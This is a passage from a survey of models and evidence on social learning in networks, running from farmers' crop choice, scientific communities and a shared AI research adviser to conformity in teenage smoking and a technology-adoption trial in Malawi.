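In *Learning from Neighbors*, Bala and Goyal (1996) study farmers who choose between two crops every season. The old crop succeeds half the time. The new crop succeeds with probability π > 1/2 if it is better than the old one, and with probability 1 − π if it is worse. Each farmer starts with some belief about the new crop and sows whichever crop looks better. They then see their own and their neighbours' harvests and use Bayes' rule to update their belief on this evidence. If π is 0.6, each good harvest of the new crop multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4, or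 1.5, and each bad harvest divides them by 1.5.

These farmers are not fully rational. They never sow a crop just to learn about it, and they learn from how their neighbours' crops turn out but not from which crops their neighbours choose.

Bala and Goyal prove that if a chain of observation leads from every farmer to every other, all farmers earn the same in the long run. If Ann watches Bob, and Bob keeps using a crop that pays more than hers, she eventually sees enough of his harvests to switch. Ann must therefore earn at least as much as Bob, Bob must earn at least as much as anyone he watches, and so on along the chain until it returns to Ann.

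But equal earnings need not be the highest possible. In one example, infinitely many farmers live along a line, and each watches the two neighbours on either side and five farmers whom everyone watches, the "Royal Family". The new crop is better, with π = 0.6, and every farmer initially gives this a probability between 50% and 69%, so all of them sow it. With probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, all five royal harvests fail in the first season. Each farmer then sees at least five failures and at most three successes, their own and their two neighbours'. The difference of at least two failures divides the odds that the new crop is better by at least 2.25, which pushes every belief below one half. Everyone returns permanently to the old crop, although infinitely many farmers had a good harvest that season.

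Without the Royal Family, the farmers on the line settle on the better crop with probability one. The line contains infinitely many neighbourhoods that share no members, and each has some chance of never having a run of failures bad enough to make its farmers abandon the new crop. At least one neighbourhood therefore keeps growing it, and the other farmers learn from that neighbourhood. In simulations of a finite ring, the probability that everyone ends up with the worse crop fell roughly exponentially as the number of farmers grew. Stubborn farmers also protect a population, because those who start out almost certain that the new crop is better are likely to keep sowing it even when the Royal Family's harvests fail.

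### A worked case of early bad luck

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, applied the model to scientists. In its opening example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, choose between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. C and D believe the new treatment is better and test it, while A and B work on the old one. A test gives a bad result with probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Suppose both tests give bad results.

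| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the four share their results, nobody's belief remains above one half, so all of them drop the better treatment for good. If D had seen only her own result, she would have run another test.

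The first two results are both bad with probability 0.4², or 16%, but the group can also give up later. Suppose every test comes out either good or bad. If everyone sees every result, the group stops once bad results outnumber good ones by two, which eventually happens with probability (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. If C and D saw only their own results, C would eventually give up with probability 2/3 and D with probability 4/9, so both would give up with probability 30%. But if the researchers were completely isolated, A and B would never hear that the treatment works. A sparse network can keep some researchers apart for a while and still pass on their results.

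Zollman then simulated larger groups on three networks: a ring, a ring with one member whom everyone sees, and a complete network. The ring was the most accurate and the complete network the fastest. He also tested every connected network of three to six scientists. Among those with six, the share of possible links that were present best predicted accuracy, and networks with fewer links tended to be more accurate. Removing any single link would have disconnected four of the five most accurate networks. The five fastest were complete or lacked at most three links.

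He traced the difference to how widely unlucky results spread. After disappointing results for the new method, about four times as many scientists changed their minds in a complete network of six as in the most accurate network of that size. When only one scientist was still testing the new method, that scientist was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round in the complete network. A sparse network therefore stays diverse for longer, which allows more time for better evidence to arrive.

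### How far the advantage of sparse networks extends

Zollman reported that the three networks ranked in the same order however much the two methods differed in quality. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage often disappeared.

In the original simulations, the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each scientist makes 1,000 trials per round. The new method produces one extra success per thousand trials on average, while chance typically shifts the count by about 16, so it is extremely hard to tell which method is better. With ten scientists, the ring's lead in accuracy was below two percentage points once the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and it was zero at 52.5% and above.

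Larger groups also need less protection from bad luck, because they collect more data. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, a ring chose the better method in 100% of runs and a complete network in 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20. Smaller batches of data increased the ring's lead in accuracy, because short runs of results are more often misleading.

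Sparse networks therefore improve accuracy only where learning is hard because the options are similar, there are few researchers and they have little data. Rosenstock and colleagues found no case in which the complete network was more accurate under Zollman's rule. But they cite work by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. In that model, the complete network does better than the ring if agents do this often enough.

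They also point out that withholding information is an odd way to fix a lack of it. A community can guard against early mistakes and preserve diversity without hiding results, for example by having some members keep testing the less promising option or by requiring more data before anyone abandons a theory. Nobody knows how many real fields resemble the hard cases, so the simulations are a reason to check whether too much communication does harm, but not to assume that it does.

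### Private signals and a required share of neighbours

People often have to decide long before they see any results. A voter hears arguments for both candidates but learns how the winner governs only after the election. *Threshold learning dynamics in social networks* (González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2010) models such cases with two strategies, one better than the other, and the following rule.

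1. A random agent receives a signal about which strategy is better. The signal is correct with probability *p*, which is above one half.
2. If the signal favours the agent's current strategy, nothing changes.
3. If it favours the other strategy, the agent switches only when the share of its neighbours using that strategy exceeds a threshold τ.

At the start, every agent adopts the strategy that its first signal favours, so a share *p* of them begin with the right one. If *p* is 0.6, everyone in a large complete network sees 60% support for the right strategy and 40% for the wrong one.

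| Threshold | Can agents switch to the right strategy? | Can they switch to the wrong one? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Yes | Endless turnover, with about 60% right |
| 50% | Yes | No | Everyone right |
| 80% | No | No | Frozen, with 60% right |

With the low threshold, in each round 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the population switches to the right strategy and 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% switches away from it, so the total stays the same. With the middle threshold, the share who are wrong shrinks as 0.4 × exp(−0.6*t*), which leaves about 2% after five rounds. In general, the share *x* who are right changes at the rate

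*dx*/*dt* = *p*(1 − *x*) [if *x* ≥ τ] − (1 − *p*)*x* [if 1 − *x* ≥ τ],

where each term counts only if its condition holds. Starting from *x* = *p*, the population learns the right answer exactly when τ lies between 1 − *p* and *p*. It freezes above that range and keeps turning over below it.

The change between regimes is abrupt, as in a phase transition. In an infinite population, raising the threshold from 39% to 41% makes the final share of agents using the right strategy jump from 60% to 100%, without taking intermediate values. Once agents can switch only to the right strategy, each switch increases its support and makes the next switch no harder, so switching continues until all agents use it.

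In a finite population, random fluctuations make the boundary less sharp. With 10,000 agents in the turnover regime, the share using the right strategy fluctuates around 60% with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. If the threshold is 35%, that share would have to reach 65% to block further switches to the wrong strategy, which is ten standard deviations away. In a village of thirty households, the expected number using the right strategy is eighteen, and twenty would be enough to block those switches. This soon happens, and from then on households can switch only to the right strategy. González-Avella and colleagues found that the time a population spends in turnover grows exponentially with its size.

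Local networks widen the range of thresholds at which everyone learns. When *p* is 0.6 and the threshold is 30%, a complete network has endless turnover. On a grid where everyone has eight neighbours, the same threshold means an agent needs at least three neighbours on the other strategy before it can switch. At the start, about 32% of the agents on the right strategy have too few neighbours on the wrong one to switch, but only 5% of those on the wrong strategy have too few neighbours on the right one. Patches of agreement on the right strategy form and then spread. The simulations gave the same result with 56 neighbours per agent, but with 828 the grid behaved like a complete network.

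This result about accuracy does not depend on the mechanism in Zollman's model, because agents here keep receiving evidence about both strategies whichever they choose. They have difficulty learning which is better because they remember only their current strategy. An agent that kept count of its signals would be right about 97% of the time after a hundred signals, without consulting anyone. The three regimes therefore describe people who act on their latest signal and check it against what others are doing.

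### Search on a rugged landscape

Choosing between two crops is simpler than designing a whole way of farming. For example, a household may have to decide both when to sow and how deeply to flood its field, and its yield may depend on the combination.

| | Shallow flooding | Deep flooding |
|---|---|---|
| **Early sowing** | 6 | 3 |
| **Late sowing** | 4 | 9 |

A household that sows early and floods shallowly gets 6. Changing the date alone lowers this to 4, and changing the depth alone lowers it to 3, so a household that tries one change at a time never reaches the 9 it would get by changing both. Its position is a local peak, and a landscape with many such peaks is called rugged.

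The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed with Simon Levin, generates landscapes of any size. A solution consists of *N* yes-or-no choices. Each choice makes a random contribution that depends on it and on *K* others, and the payoff is the average of the *N* contributions. If *K* is zero, every choice can be improved separately and there is a single peak. If every contribution depends on all the choices, the payoffs of neighbouring solutions, which differ in one choice, are unrelated. With 15 choices, each of the 32,768 solutions then has a 1 in 16 chance of beating all 15 of its neighbours, so there are 2,048 local peaks on average.

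In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents searching such a landscape together. Each agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change of its own. Agents on a lattice found better solutions in the long run than agents in a complete network, where everyone soon copied the same early success and got stuck on its peak. Like Zollman's ring, the lattice improved accuracy by keeping its members diverse. Researchers in this field call a network efficient if information crosses it in few steps, so this result favours inefficient networks.

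In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reached the opposite conclusion after an experiment with people. They arranged participants in eight different networks and let them search a rugged landscape for high payoffs. People in the efficient networks did better and explored more.

### The best network depends on how agents copy

In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) argue that the two studies reached different results because people do not copy the way Lazer and Friedman's agents did. People in Mason and Watts's experiment saw the solutions of three others and were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or all three of them shared.

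To test this explanation, Barkoczi and Galesic simulated 100 agents for 200 rounds on ten networks: a complete network, a lattice, and eight built like those in the experiment. Every agent had 19 neighbours, except in the complete network. The complex landscape had *N* = 15 and *K* = 7. The simulation raised payoffs to the eighth power, which made most of its solutions mediocre. For example, a solution with 80% of the best raw payoff was worth only 17% of the best after this change.

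In each round, an agent sampled three or nine of its neighbours at random. Under one rule it considered the solution with the highest payoff in the sample, and under the other the most common solution. The agent adopted that solution only if it had a higher payoff than the agent's own. Otherwise the agent tried changing one of its own 15 choices and kept the change if its payoff rose.

| | Copy the best of three | Copy the most common of three |
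|---|---|---|
| Speed on the complex landscape | Faster early gains | Slower |
| Final payoff on the complex landscape | Lower | Higher, on all ten networks |
| Diversity in a complete network | Soon a single solution | Several solutions survive |
| Networks with the higher final payoff | Inefficient | Efficient |

At the start, three sampled neighbours almost never share a solution, so agents who look for the most common one find none and search on their own. They begin copying only when several agents have already adopted the same solution. This slows copying, so an efficient network helps by spreading the few solutions that have proved successful. Agents who copy the best solution instead do so so readily that a slow network helps by delaying their copying.

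Across the ten networks, the final payoff rose with the diameter (the largest number of steps between any two agents) when agents copied the best, with a correlation of 0.83, and fell with it when they copied the majority, with a correlation of −0.77. Under both rules, agents did better with small samples than with large ones, again because small samples left more searching to the individual. On a landscape with a single peak, agents eventually found the best solution under every rule, and they found it fastest when they copied the best.

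The explanation fits both earlier studies, but it doesn't prove what the participants were doing, since Barkoczi and Galesic do not know exactly which rules the participants followed. Their majority rule is also much safer than ordinary conformity, because an agent adopts the common solution only if it is better than its own. A popular mistake therefore cannot spread to anyone who is already doing better. Within each simulated population, every agent followed the same rule, while people in real groups follow different ones.

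Evidence from outside the laboratory fits neither camp completely. Platt and Romero (2018), in *Network Structure, Efficiency, and Performance in WikiProjects*, studied groups of Wikipedia editors who look after articles on a shared theme. They linked editors who worked on the same article. They measured speed by how few revisions an article needed to rise a grade, and final quality by the share of articles that reached "good" or "featured" status. Faster projects generally reached lower quality. But projects whose editors had fewer co-editors on average tended to do better on both measures, and those with short paths between editors had higher quality. Quality was lower where a few editors had far more collaborators than the rest. These are correlations, and a project's subject might influence both its network and its quality.

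### Foraging with an adjustable range

Copying has a further drawback when agents use up what they find. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (Li, Rahimian and Fang, 2025) simulates fifty foragers searching a square for 6,000 items of food, usually grouped in ten patches. A forager with neither food nor a signal to follow takes long steps in random directions. Once it finds food, it searches the area in short steps and sends out a signal, and any forager still looking for food within a distance ρ moves towards the sender. The square's sides have length 1, so at ρ = 0.7 nearly every signal reaches all the foragers.

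Without signals, foragers spent about 90% of their time looking for new patches. As the signals' range grew, they spent more time collecting food, but beyond a certain point they spent much of their time walking to patches that others emptied before they arrived. The group collected food fastest at a range of about 0.15. At that range, the foragers formed an average of seven or eight clusters, so they searched several parts of the square at once.

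The same intermediate range gave the steadiest supply of food. With a very long range, the whole group gathered at one patch, exhausted it, and then found nothing for a long time. Li and colleagues conclude that an intermediate range achieves all the aims at once, but their own results contradict this, because food was divided most equally at the longest range.

Adding dangerous places increased the best range, because foragers benefit from hearing warnings from further away. Foragers also collected food faster when the simulation included one harmless patch that they mistakenly avoided, apparently because they had less ground to search.

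This model mainly measures speed. Each run ends once the foragers have taken 30% of the food, and there is no single right answer to agree on. The model's optimum therefore supports Zollman's and Lazer and Friedman's results only by analogy. Agents in those studies do badly in dense networks because they stop looking for something better. The foragers also interfere with each other, and they use up the food, whereas a good farming method remains available however many people copy it.

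### A scientific community with a shared AI adviser

Scientists who consult the same AI system all get advice from one source, much as Bala and Goyal's farmers all watch the Royal Family. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, use an NK landscape to examine how this could affect a field. In their simulation, 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about method. Ten are computational, such as how to analyse data, and the AI adviser can help only with these. The other ten cover matters such as how to work with patients. Each team has the expertise to explore only some of the 20 by itself.

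In every round, a team copies its most successful neighbour with a probability of, say, 10%. Otherwise, it either tries changing one decision or asks the adviser. It adopts a new approach only if this improves its results. The basic adviser gives every team the ten computational decisions of the team currently doing best. It works like a neighbour everyone can see, except that teams can copy only half of its decisions.

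The outcome depended on how far the two halves of the problem could be separated. Fazelpour and colleagues measure this by the share of dependencies that stay within a half, counting each decision's dependence on itself. If each decision interacts with nine others, the share is 100% when all nine are in its own half and 60% when four are in the other half. With a share of 80% or more, light or moderate use of the adviser improved the final results. With 70% or less, using the adviser made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. The leading team's data analysis may suit only its own patients.

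The basic adviser reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. Diversity fell most on separable problems, but final results could still improve there because the teams were converging on something good. On entangled problems it fell less, but results did not improve, partly because the teams had spent rounds on useless advice instead of exploring.

The adviser produced large early gains for teams with both narrow and broad expertise, but these gains did not always last. Teams that could explore only five of the 20 decisions often kept a small advantage to the end. For teams that could explore 15, the early gains often turned into losses, because they agreed before finding the better approaches they could have reached on their own. A community that judged the adviser by its first results would therefore misjudge it. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) describes a similar narrowing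 without an adviser. When simulated scientists strongly preferred theories that appeared to outperform their own, they converged on a few of them and lost the variety they needed to find new ones.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the adviser copied a random team from the top tenth instead of the single best team. This helped on separable problems, even under heavy use, but not on entangled ones, where the advice was still not tailored to the team's situation. In the second, the adviser looked at all 20 of a team's decisions and named the one computational change that would help that team most. This improved final results on both kinds of problem, and with light use it preserved or slightly increased diversity, because different teams received different advice. The gains were larger when teams focused their own exploration on decisions the adviser could not help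 with.

The personalised adviser is highly idealised because it knows everything about a team's methods and predicts the effect of each change perfectly. A version that sometimes erred showed the same pattern with slightly smaller benefits. The teams are also idealised because they see the true value of any approach as soon as they consider it, whereas in Zollman's model a better treatment can look worse for several rounds. When these teams get bad advice, they lose only the round they spent asking for it. Real researchers may build on bad advice for years before they notice the mistake.

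## Choices that follow the group average, and evidence from real communities

A household in the seed village watches the harvests of particular neighbours, but a teenager deciding whether to smoke may respond to how common smoking is among people of the same age, most of whom the teenager has never met. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) modelled this kind of choice as depending on a private benefit, a wish to match the average the person expects in their group, and a random personal taste.

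### One equation for the group average

Durlauf uses smoking among teenagers in one city as an example. Not smoking counts as +1 and smoking as −1, and *m* is the average choice that the teenagers expect. If they expect 60% not to smoke and 40% to smoke, *m* is 0.2. Each teenager's decision then depends on three things.

- The private benefit, or bias, is worth *h* to a non-smoker and −*h* to a smoker. It reflects influences such as parents' education and advertising against cigarettes.
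- Being out of step with the group costs a non-smoker *J*(1 − *m*) and a smoker *J*(1 + *m*), where *J* measures the wish to conform.
- Personal taste, such as a reaction to tobacco, varies at random from one teenager to the next.

Before tastes come in, not smoking is ahead by 2(*h* + *Jm*). If differences in taste follow the logistic curve behind the logit response, a teenager chooses not to smoke with probability

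1 / (1 + exp(−2β(*h* + *Jm*))),

where a larger β means that tastes vary less. The average choice is this probability minus the probability of smoking, which works out at tanh(β(*h* + *Jm*)). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Brock and Durlauf assume that people's expectations are correct, so the average that results must be the one that people expected:

*m* = tanh(β(*h* + *Jm*)).

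In physics, this equation is the mean-field approximation to the Ising model. In Brock and Durlauf's model it is exact, because agents respond to the average choice they expect from the group, not to the actual choices of particular neighbours.

### Two stable averages and a sudden collapse

The equation can be solved with a graph that has the average people expect on the horizontal axis and the average that results on the vertical axis. Solutions lie where the S-shaped curve crosses the 45-degree line. Without a bias, the curve's slope at the centre is β*J*. If β*J* is 1 or less, the curve crosses the line only at the centre, where half the teenagers smoke. If β*J* is above 1, it crosses the line three times.

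At β*J* = 1.5 the crossings are at 0 and about ±0.86, so 50%, 7% or 93% smoke. The even split is unstable. Suppose each year's teenagers expect last year's figure to hold. If the first group expects 40% to smoke, 35% do, and the share falls to 29% and then 23% in the following years, until it settles at 7%. If the first group expects 60%, the share climbs to 93%.

A bias against smoking shifts the curve and moves the crossings.

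| Bias βh | Smokers if nobody cared about the group | Smokers in the high state | Smokers in the low state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 93% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 82% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 35% | No such state | 3% |

The high state disappears when the curve only just touches the line, which happens where the curve's slope, β*J*(1 − *m*²), equals 1. For β*J* = 1.5 this gives *m* = −0.58, and substituting it into the equation gives a bias of β*h* = 0.21. Just below this bias, 79% of teenagers smoke, although only 40% would if they ignored each other. Just above it, only the low solution remains, with 4% smoking.

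If the campaign that produced the bias then ends and the bias returns to zero, smoking rises only to 7%. A smoking majority returns only if the bias reaches 0.21 in the opposite direction. Because of this dependence on the past, called hysteresis, a temporary policy can have a permanent effect if it is strong enough, and almost none if it falls slightly short.

The collapse can be slow. Blume and Durlauf note that when people in a large population revise their choices in response to its actual average, a differential equation based on the mean-field model describes the short run well. If each person revises once per round, that equation implies that a bias of 0.22 takes about 35 rounds to reduce smoking from 93% to 10%. The population spends most of those rounds near the level where the high state has just vanished. A bias of 0.3 takes about 12 rounds. Someone who evaluated the weaker campaign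 after ten rounds might wrongly conclude that it had stalled.

Even where only one solution exists, a wish to conform magnifies the effect of private incentives, because each person who changes gives the others a reason to change. Economists call this the social multiplier. For a small change in *h* it equals

1 / (1 − β*J*(1 − *m*²)).

From an even split, the multiplier is 2 when β*J* is 0.5 and 10 when β*J* is 0.9.

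Real groups contain people with different tastes, which can add solutions. Suppose half the population has a private bias of +1 and the other half −1, *J* is 2, and there is little noise. Three states are then stable: everyone chooses +1, everyone chooses −1, or everyone follows their own taste. Blume and Durlauf report that with *n* different values of the bias there can be up to 2*n* + 1 solutions. Two customs can also persist side by side if people respond only to their neighbours' expected choices. In Blume and Durlauf's example, five agents stand in a line, *J* is 1, β is about 2.8 and there is no bias. One solution has averages of −0.99, −0.88, 0, 0.88 and 0.99, so the two ends follow opposite customs and the agent in the middle is undecided. A ring or a complete network has no solutions of this kind.

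### Schooling, births outside marriage and smoking

Durlauf applies the model to dropping out of school, births outside marriage and drug use, which are yes-or-no choices with lasting consequences. In *Statistical Mechanics Approaches to Socioeconomic Behavior* he extends the model to crime and to a country's total output. Two neighbourhoods with the same incomes could have very different dropout rates because pupils in each expect different things of their peers.

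He writes that American liberals blame such problems in poor communities on a lack of other routes to success, while conservatives blame a culture that reinforces them. In the model these explanations are complementary. A community can get stuck at a high dropout rate only if the private incentive to finish school is weak, which means β*h* below 0.21 when β*J* is 1.5. Better jobs for graduates could therefore remove the high-dropout outcome even if the culture didn't change first.

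Durlauf presents these applications as ways of thinking about social problems and fits none of them to data, but he does suggest what to look for. If some communities are in a high state and others in a low one, their dropout rates should cluster around two values. Rates should also vary more between groups than the groups' characteristics can explain. If schools have 400 pupils each, and every pupil decides independently and drops out with probability 20%, chance alone gives the schools' dropout rates a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A much larger spread among otherwise similar schools would suggest that pupils influence one another, though an unmeasured difference between the schools, such as a good head teacher, would produce the same pattern.

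Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria in Economies with Social Interactions*, fit a model of this type to data on teenage smoking. They found strong influence both within schools and among friends, and at the values they estimated, most schools could have ended up in more than one state. Which state a school was in accounted for about 15% of the smoking they observed. To their surprise, students' influence on one another reduced smoking overall in the fitted model.

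### The reflection problem

Such estimates depend on strong assumptions. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, distinguishes two ways a group could influence a pupil who is thinking of leaving school. The pupil may respond to how many others drop out, which Manski calls an endogenous effect, or to the others' characteristics, such as how poor their families are, which sociologists call a contextual effect.

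Suppose each pupil has a score for disadvantage and a score for inclination to drop out. In one school system, a pupil's inclination is their own disadvantage plus half the average inclination of the class. The average inclination is then twice the average disadvantage, so each pupil's inclination equals their own disadvantage plus the class's average disadvantage. In another system, pupils ignore each other's plans, but disadvantaged classes get worse teachers, which also adds the class's average disadvantage to each pupil's inclination, so the two systems produce identical data.

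The two systems would respond differently to a policy. Suppose a payment for staying in school directly lowers the inclination of half the pupils in each class by 2 points. Where pupils influence each other, those who receive the payment end up 3 points lower and their classmates 1 point lower. In the other system, the classmates do not change.

Manski calls this the reflection problem, because the group average reflects the individual behaviour it is supposed to explain. He also shows that researchers who do not already know which group people compare themselves with cannot infer it from their behaviour. For example, data on pupils' ability, ethnicity and achievement may fit equally well the hypothesis that pupils match others of the same ability and ethnicity and the hypothesis that they ignore everyone else. Even when the groups are known, researchers can estimate the linear model only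 if people's characteristics are moderately related to their group. If every group has the same mix of people, the averages do not vary, and if everyone in a group is alike, the effect of the average cannot be separated from that of the individual's own characteristics. Manski takes no position on whether social effects exist. He argues that economists who dismiss them and sociologists who consider them fundamental can go on disagreeing because the data do not settle the matter.

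The curve in the Brock–Durlauf model partly solves this problem. In the linear example, the average inclination to drop out is always twice the average disadvantage, so no amount of data can separate the two. But an average of yes-or-no choices cannot go beyond −1 or 1, while private incentives can keep growing. With β*J* = 0.5, raising β*h* from 1 to 2 and then to 3 moves the group average from 0.90 to 0.99 and then almost to 1. Social pressure hardly increases over this range, whereas a contextual effect would typically keep growing with the group's characteristics. Durlauf points out that this difference helps researchers estimate the model without an experiment. However, the method depends on assuming the right curve, and it does not help if people choose their groups.

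### Influence, or friends who were alike already

People tend to befriend others who resemble them, which is called homophily. This makes it hard to tell whether friends influence each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing under them. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only if Joey had inspired him.

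Knowing who acted first isn't enough to separate influence from similarity between friends. Joey's jump is evidence that he loves thrills and, because Ian is his friend, that Ian does too. It therefore helps to predict Ian's jump a week later even if Joey has no influence on him. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when an unrecorded trait affects both friendship and behaviour, researchers cannot in general determine the strength of influence from observational data. One study of instant messaging users compared people who were alike on 46 recorded characteristics, but its estimate of influence could still include the effect of an unrecorded trait.

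A well-known study of obesity relied on one-sided friendships, in which Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob does not name Ann. If Bob's weight predicts Ann's better than hers predicts his, influence seems a natural explanation, but Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait, because when people copy their friends, and friends share some trait, the trait can come to predict behaviour that it does not cause. The voter model fits American counties well, but influence may not be the reason, since neighbouring counties may vote alike because similar people live in them.

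Research on fertility has run into these limits. *Do village-level normative and network factors help explain spatial variability in adolescent childbearing in rural Honduras?* compares villages where 40% of people report that the community supports adolescent births. The estimated probability that a woman had such a birth was 35% in villages with dense networks and 17% in villages with sparse ones, although the margins of error overlap. The difference is consistent with denser networks strengthening the wish to conform, but the study was observational. *Fertility in Advanced Societies*, a review, found that most of the evidence on social influence in richer countries came from small interview studies. *A data-driven approach shows that individuals' characteristics are more important than their networks in predicting fertility preferences* reports the finding stated in its title.

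Shalizi and Thomas suggest that researchers could distinguish social influence from the tendency of similar people to become friends if they measured either the traits that shape behaviour or those that shape friendship. Alternatively, researchers could run an experiment that randomises whose friends take up a practice.

### Two trained farmers per village

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment in 200 villages in Malawi. The practice was pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. It raised yields by 44% for trained farmers who adopted it, but only 9 of the 4,004 farmers in the sample had used it the year before. In each village, government advisers trained two farmers and relied on them to tell others about it. The experiment varied only how the two were chosen,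 with 50 villages for each method.

In one group of villages, the advisers picked the farmers themselves. In the others, the researchers asked households whom they consulted about farming, mapped the network, and simulated which pair would spread the practice furthest. One simulation assumed simple contagion, with a threshold of about one, meaning that a farmer learns the practice once a single contact knows it. The best pair is then usually one well-connected farmer and one on the edge of the network. Another assumed complex contagion, with a threshold of about two. The best pair in that case is two well-connected farmers who share many contacts. A cheaper version of this method used the distance between houses instead of the network.

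In the article's network of eight farmers, how far information spreads depends on the threshold, which is the number of informed contacts a farmer needs to become informed. If the threshold is one, 70% of the possible starting pairs inform everybody within two rounds. If it is two, 40% of pairs inform nobody else, and no pair reaches more than three of the other six farmers.

| Method of choosing the pair | Contacts of the two farmers | Villages with another adopter, year 2 | Year 3 |
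|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' choice | 13 and 10 | 42% | 54% |
| Network, threshold of one | 17 and 7 | 58% | 73% |
| Network, threshold of two | 17 and 13 | 67% | 85% |
| Distance, threshold of two | 9 and 6 | 53% | 73% |

The third-year figures cover 141 villages. By then, 11% of farmers in the villages with two well-connected trainees had adopted pit planting, compared with 7.5% where the advisers chose the trainees, but this difference could be due to chance. The difference in the share of villages where the practice spread at all is statistically significant. The advantage of the two-contact method over the one-contact method is not significant in either year. The trial therefore gives good evidence for training well-connected farmers, but weaker evidence that the threshold is two.

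Mapping a network is expensive, and using distance instead worked poorly because farmers with many close neighbours tended to have little land and few contacts. Simulations on the Malawi data suggest an easier method, in which an adviser asks a few randomly chosen farmers whom they talk to about farming and follows up the names. About seven interviews would achieve 84–90% of the gains from the full map.

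### One exposure, several, or evidence about the harvest

The main evidence against simple contagion comes from the villages where pit planting did not spread. Simulations with a threshold of one predicted that it would spread to at least one surveyed farmer by the second year in 85% of the villages where advisers chose the trainees, but it did so in only 42%. A lack of conversation does not seem to explain the gap, since about 18% of farmers reported discussing pit planting with a trained farmer each year.

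Beaman and colleagues also compared individual farmers. In every village they knew whom each of the three simulation-based methods would have picked, though not whom the advisers would have picked. They could therefore remove the problem of homophily by comparing farmers with the same kinds of contacts in villages where chance had led to different people being trained. In the first year, two trained contacts raised the share of farmers who had heard of pit planting by 8.4 percentage points, from a base of 22%, while one raised it by only 0.2. In the second year, two trained contacts raised adoption by 3.9 points and one by 1.2.

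The difference in adoption is not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not establish a threshold, because the comparison tests only whether two contacts have more effect than one, not whether they have more than twice the effect. If each contact independently had a small chance of persuading a farmer, two would persuade about twice as many farmers as one without any threshold. The adoption estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. A 2018 version of the study stated that most farmers need to learn from multiple people before they adopt. The published article says only that the results are consistent with a model in which many farmers do.

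Beaman and colleagues derive the threshold from the difficulty of learning about a practice, not from a wish to conform or from payoffs that depend on what others do. Pit planting works whatever the neighbours plant, so these farmers resemble the households with the new seed more than those sharing a machine. Finding out about a practice takes time and may mean admitting ignorance, so a farmer with only one informed contact may not bother, expecting to hear too little to change their mind. A village where few people know about the practice can therefore stay uninformed, even though the first farmer to adopt would lose nothing by being alone.

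Knowledge rose in the first year and adoption in the second, which fits this account. The two-contact method also did best in villages where few people had ever tried pit planting, raising adoption by 8.3 points in the third year, compared with 2.1 for the one-contact method. It helped farmers on flat land as well, where the practice works best, but people who conform and have a stronger private incentive would show the same pattern.

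The mechanism may differ from one practice to another. Beaman and colleagues expect high thresholds where results are noisy, as harvests are, and suggest that simple contagion may suit plain news, such as the fact that a lender has started offering loans. They cite work by Banerjee and colleagues in which microfinance spread faster in Indian villages when central people heard of it first. That finding fits either mechanism, because news that starts at the centre of a network also has less far to travel under simple contagion. Given enough time and talk, however, it hardly matters who hears first under simple contagion, because news that starts at the edge soon reaches the centre. Telling a few more people at random then helps more than finding the best people to tell.

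Recent advice on how to introduce a practice still depends on whether contagion is simple or complex. According to *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026), planners should look for highly connected hubs if it is simple, and for clusters whose members hear the same message from several people if it is complex. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) offers a way to tell the two apart, but homophily complicates any such method when the data are observational. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (2025) indicates that the network may also change, so a map drawn before a programme starts may misrepresent the contacts through which the practice spreads.

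Young's test for a late acceleration in adoption cannot yet distinguish between the explanations in Malawi. The test applies only once half the population has adopted, and after three years adoption had reached only 11% in the most successful group of villages.

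## Laboratory tests of how people respond to neighbours

In a laboratory, researchers can set the network, the payoffs and what each person sees, and then compare every choice with the one an update rule predicts. In Malawi, they could choose which farmers to train but not who talked to whom.

### How often people depart from the best reply

Under the logit rule, people make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) tested this with data from two experiments, which *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) describes in detail. The 260 participants played in groups of twenty for 150 rounds. In the first experiment they sat on a ring, each with two neighbours on each side. In each round they chose red or blue and earned 1 unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Half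 the participants also earned a bonus for choosing red, and the other half, who sat between them, earned it for choosing blue. Before each round they saw only their neighbours' last choices.

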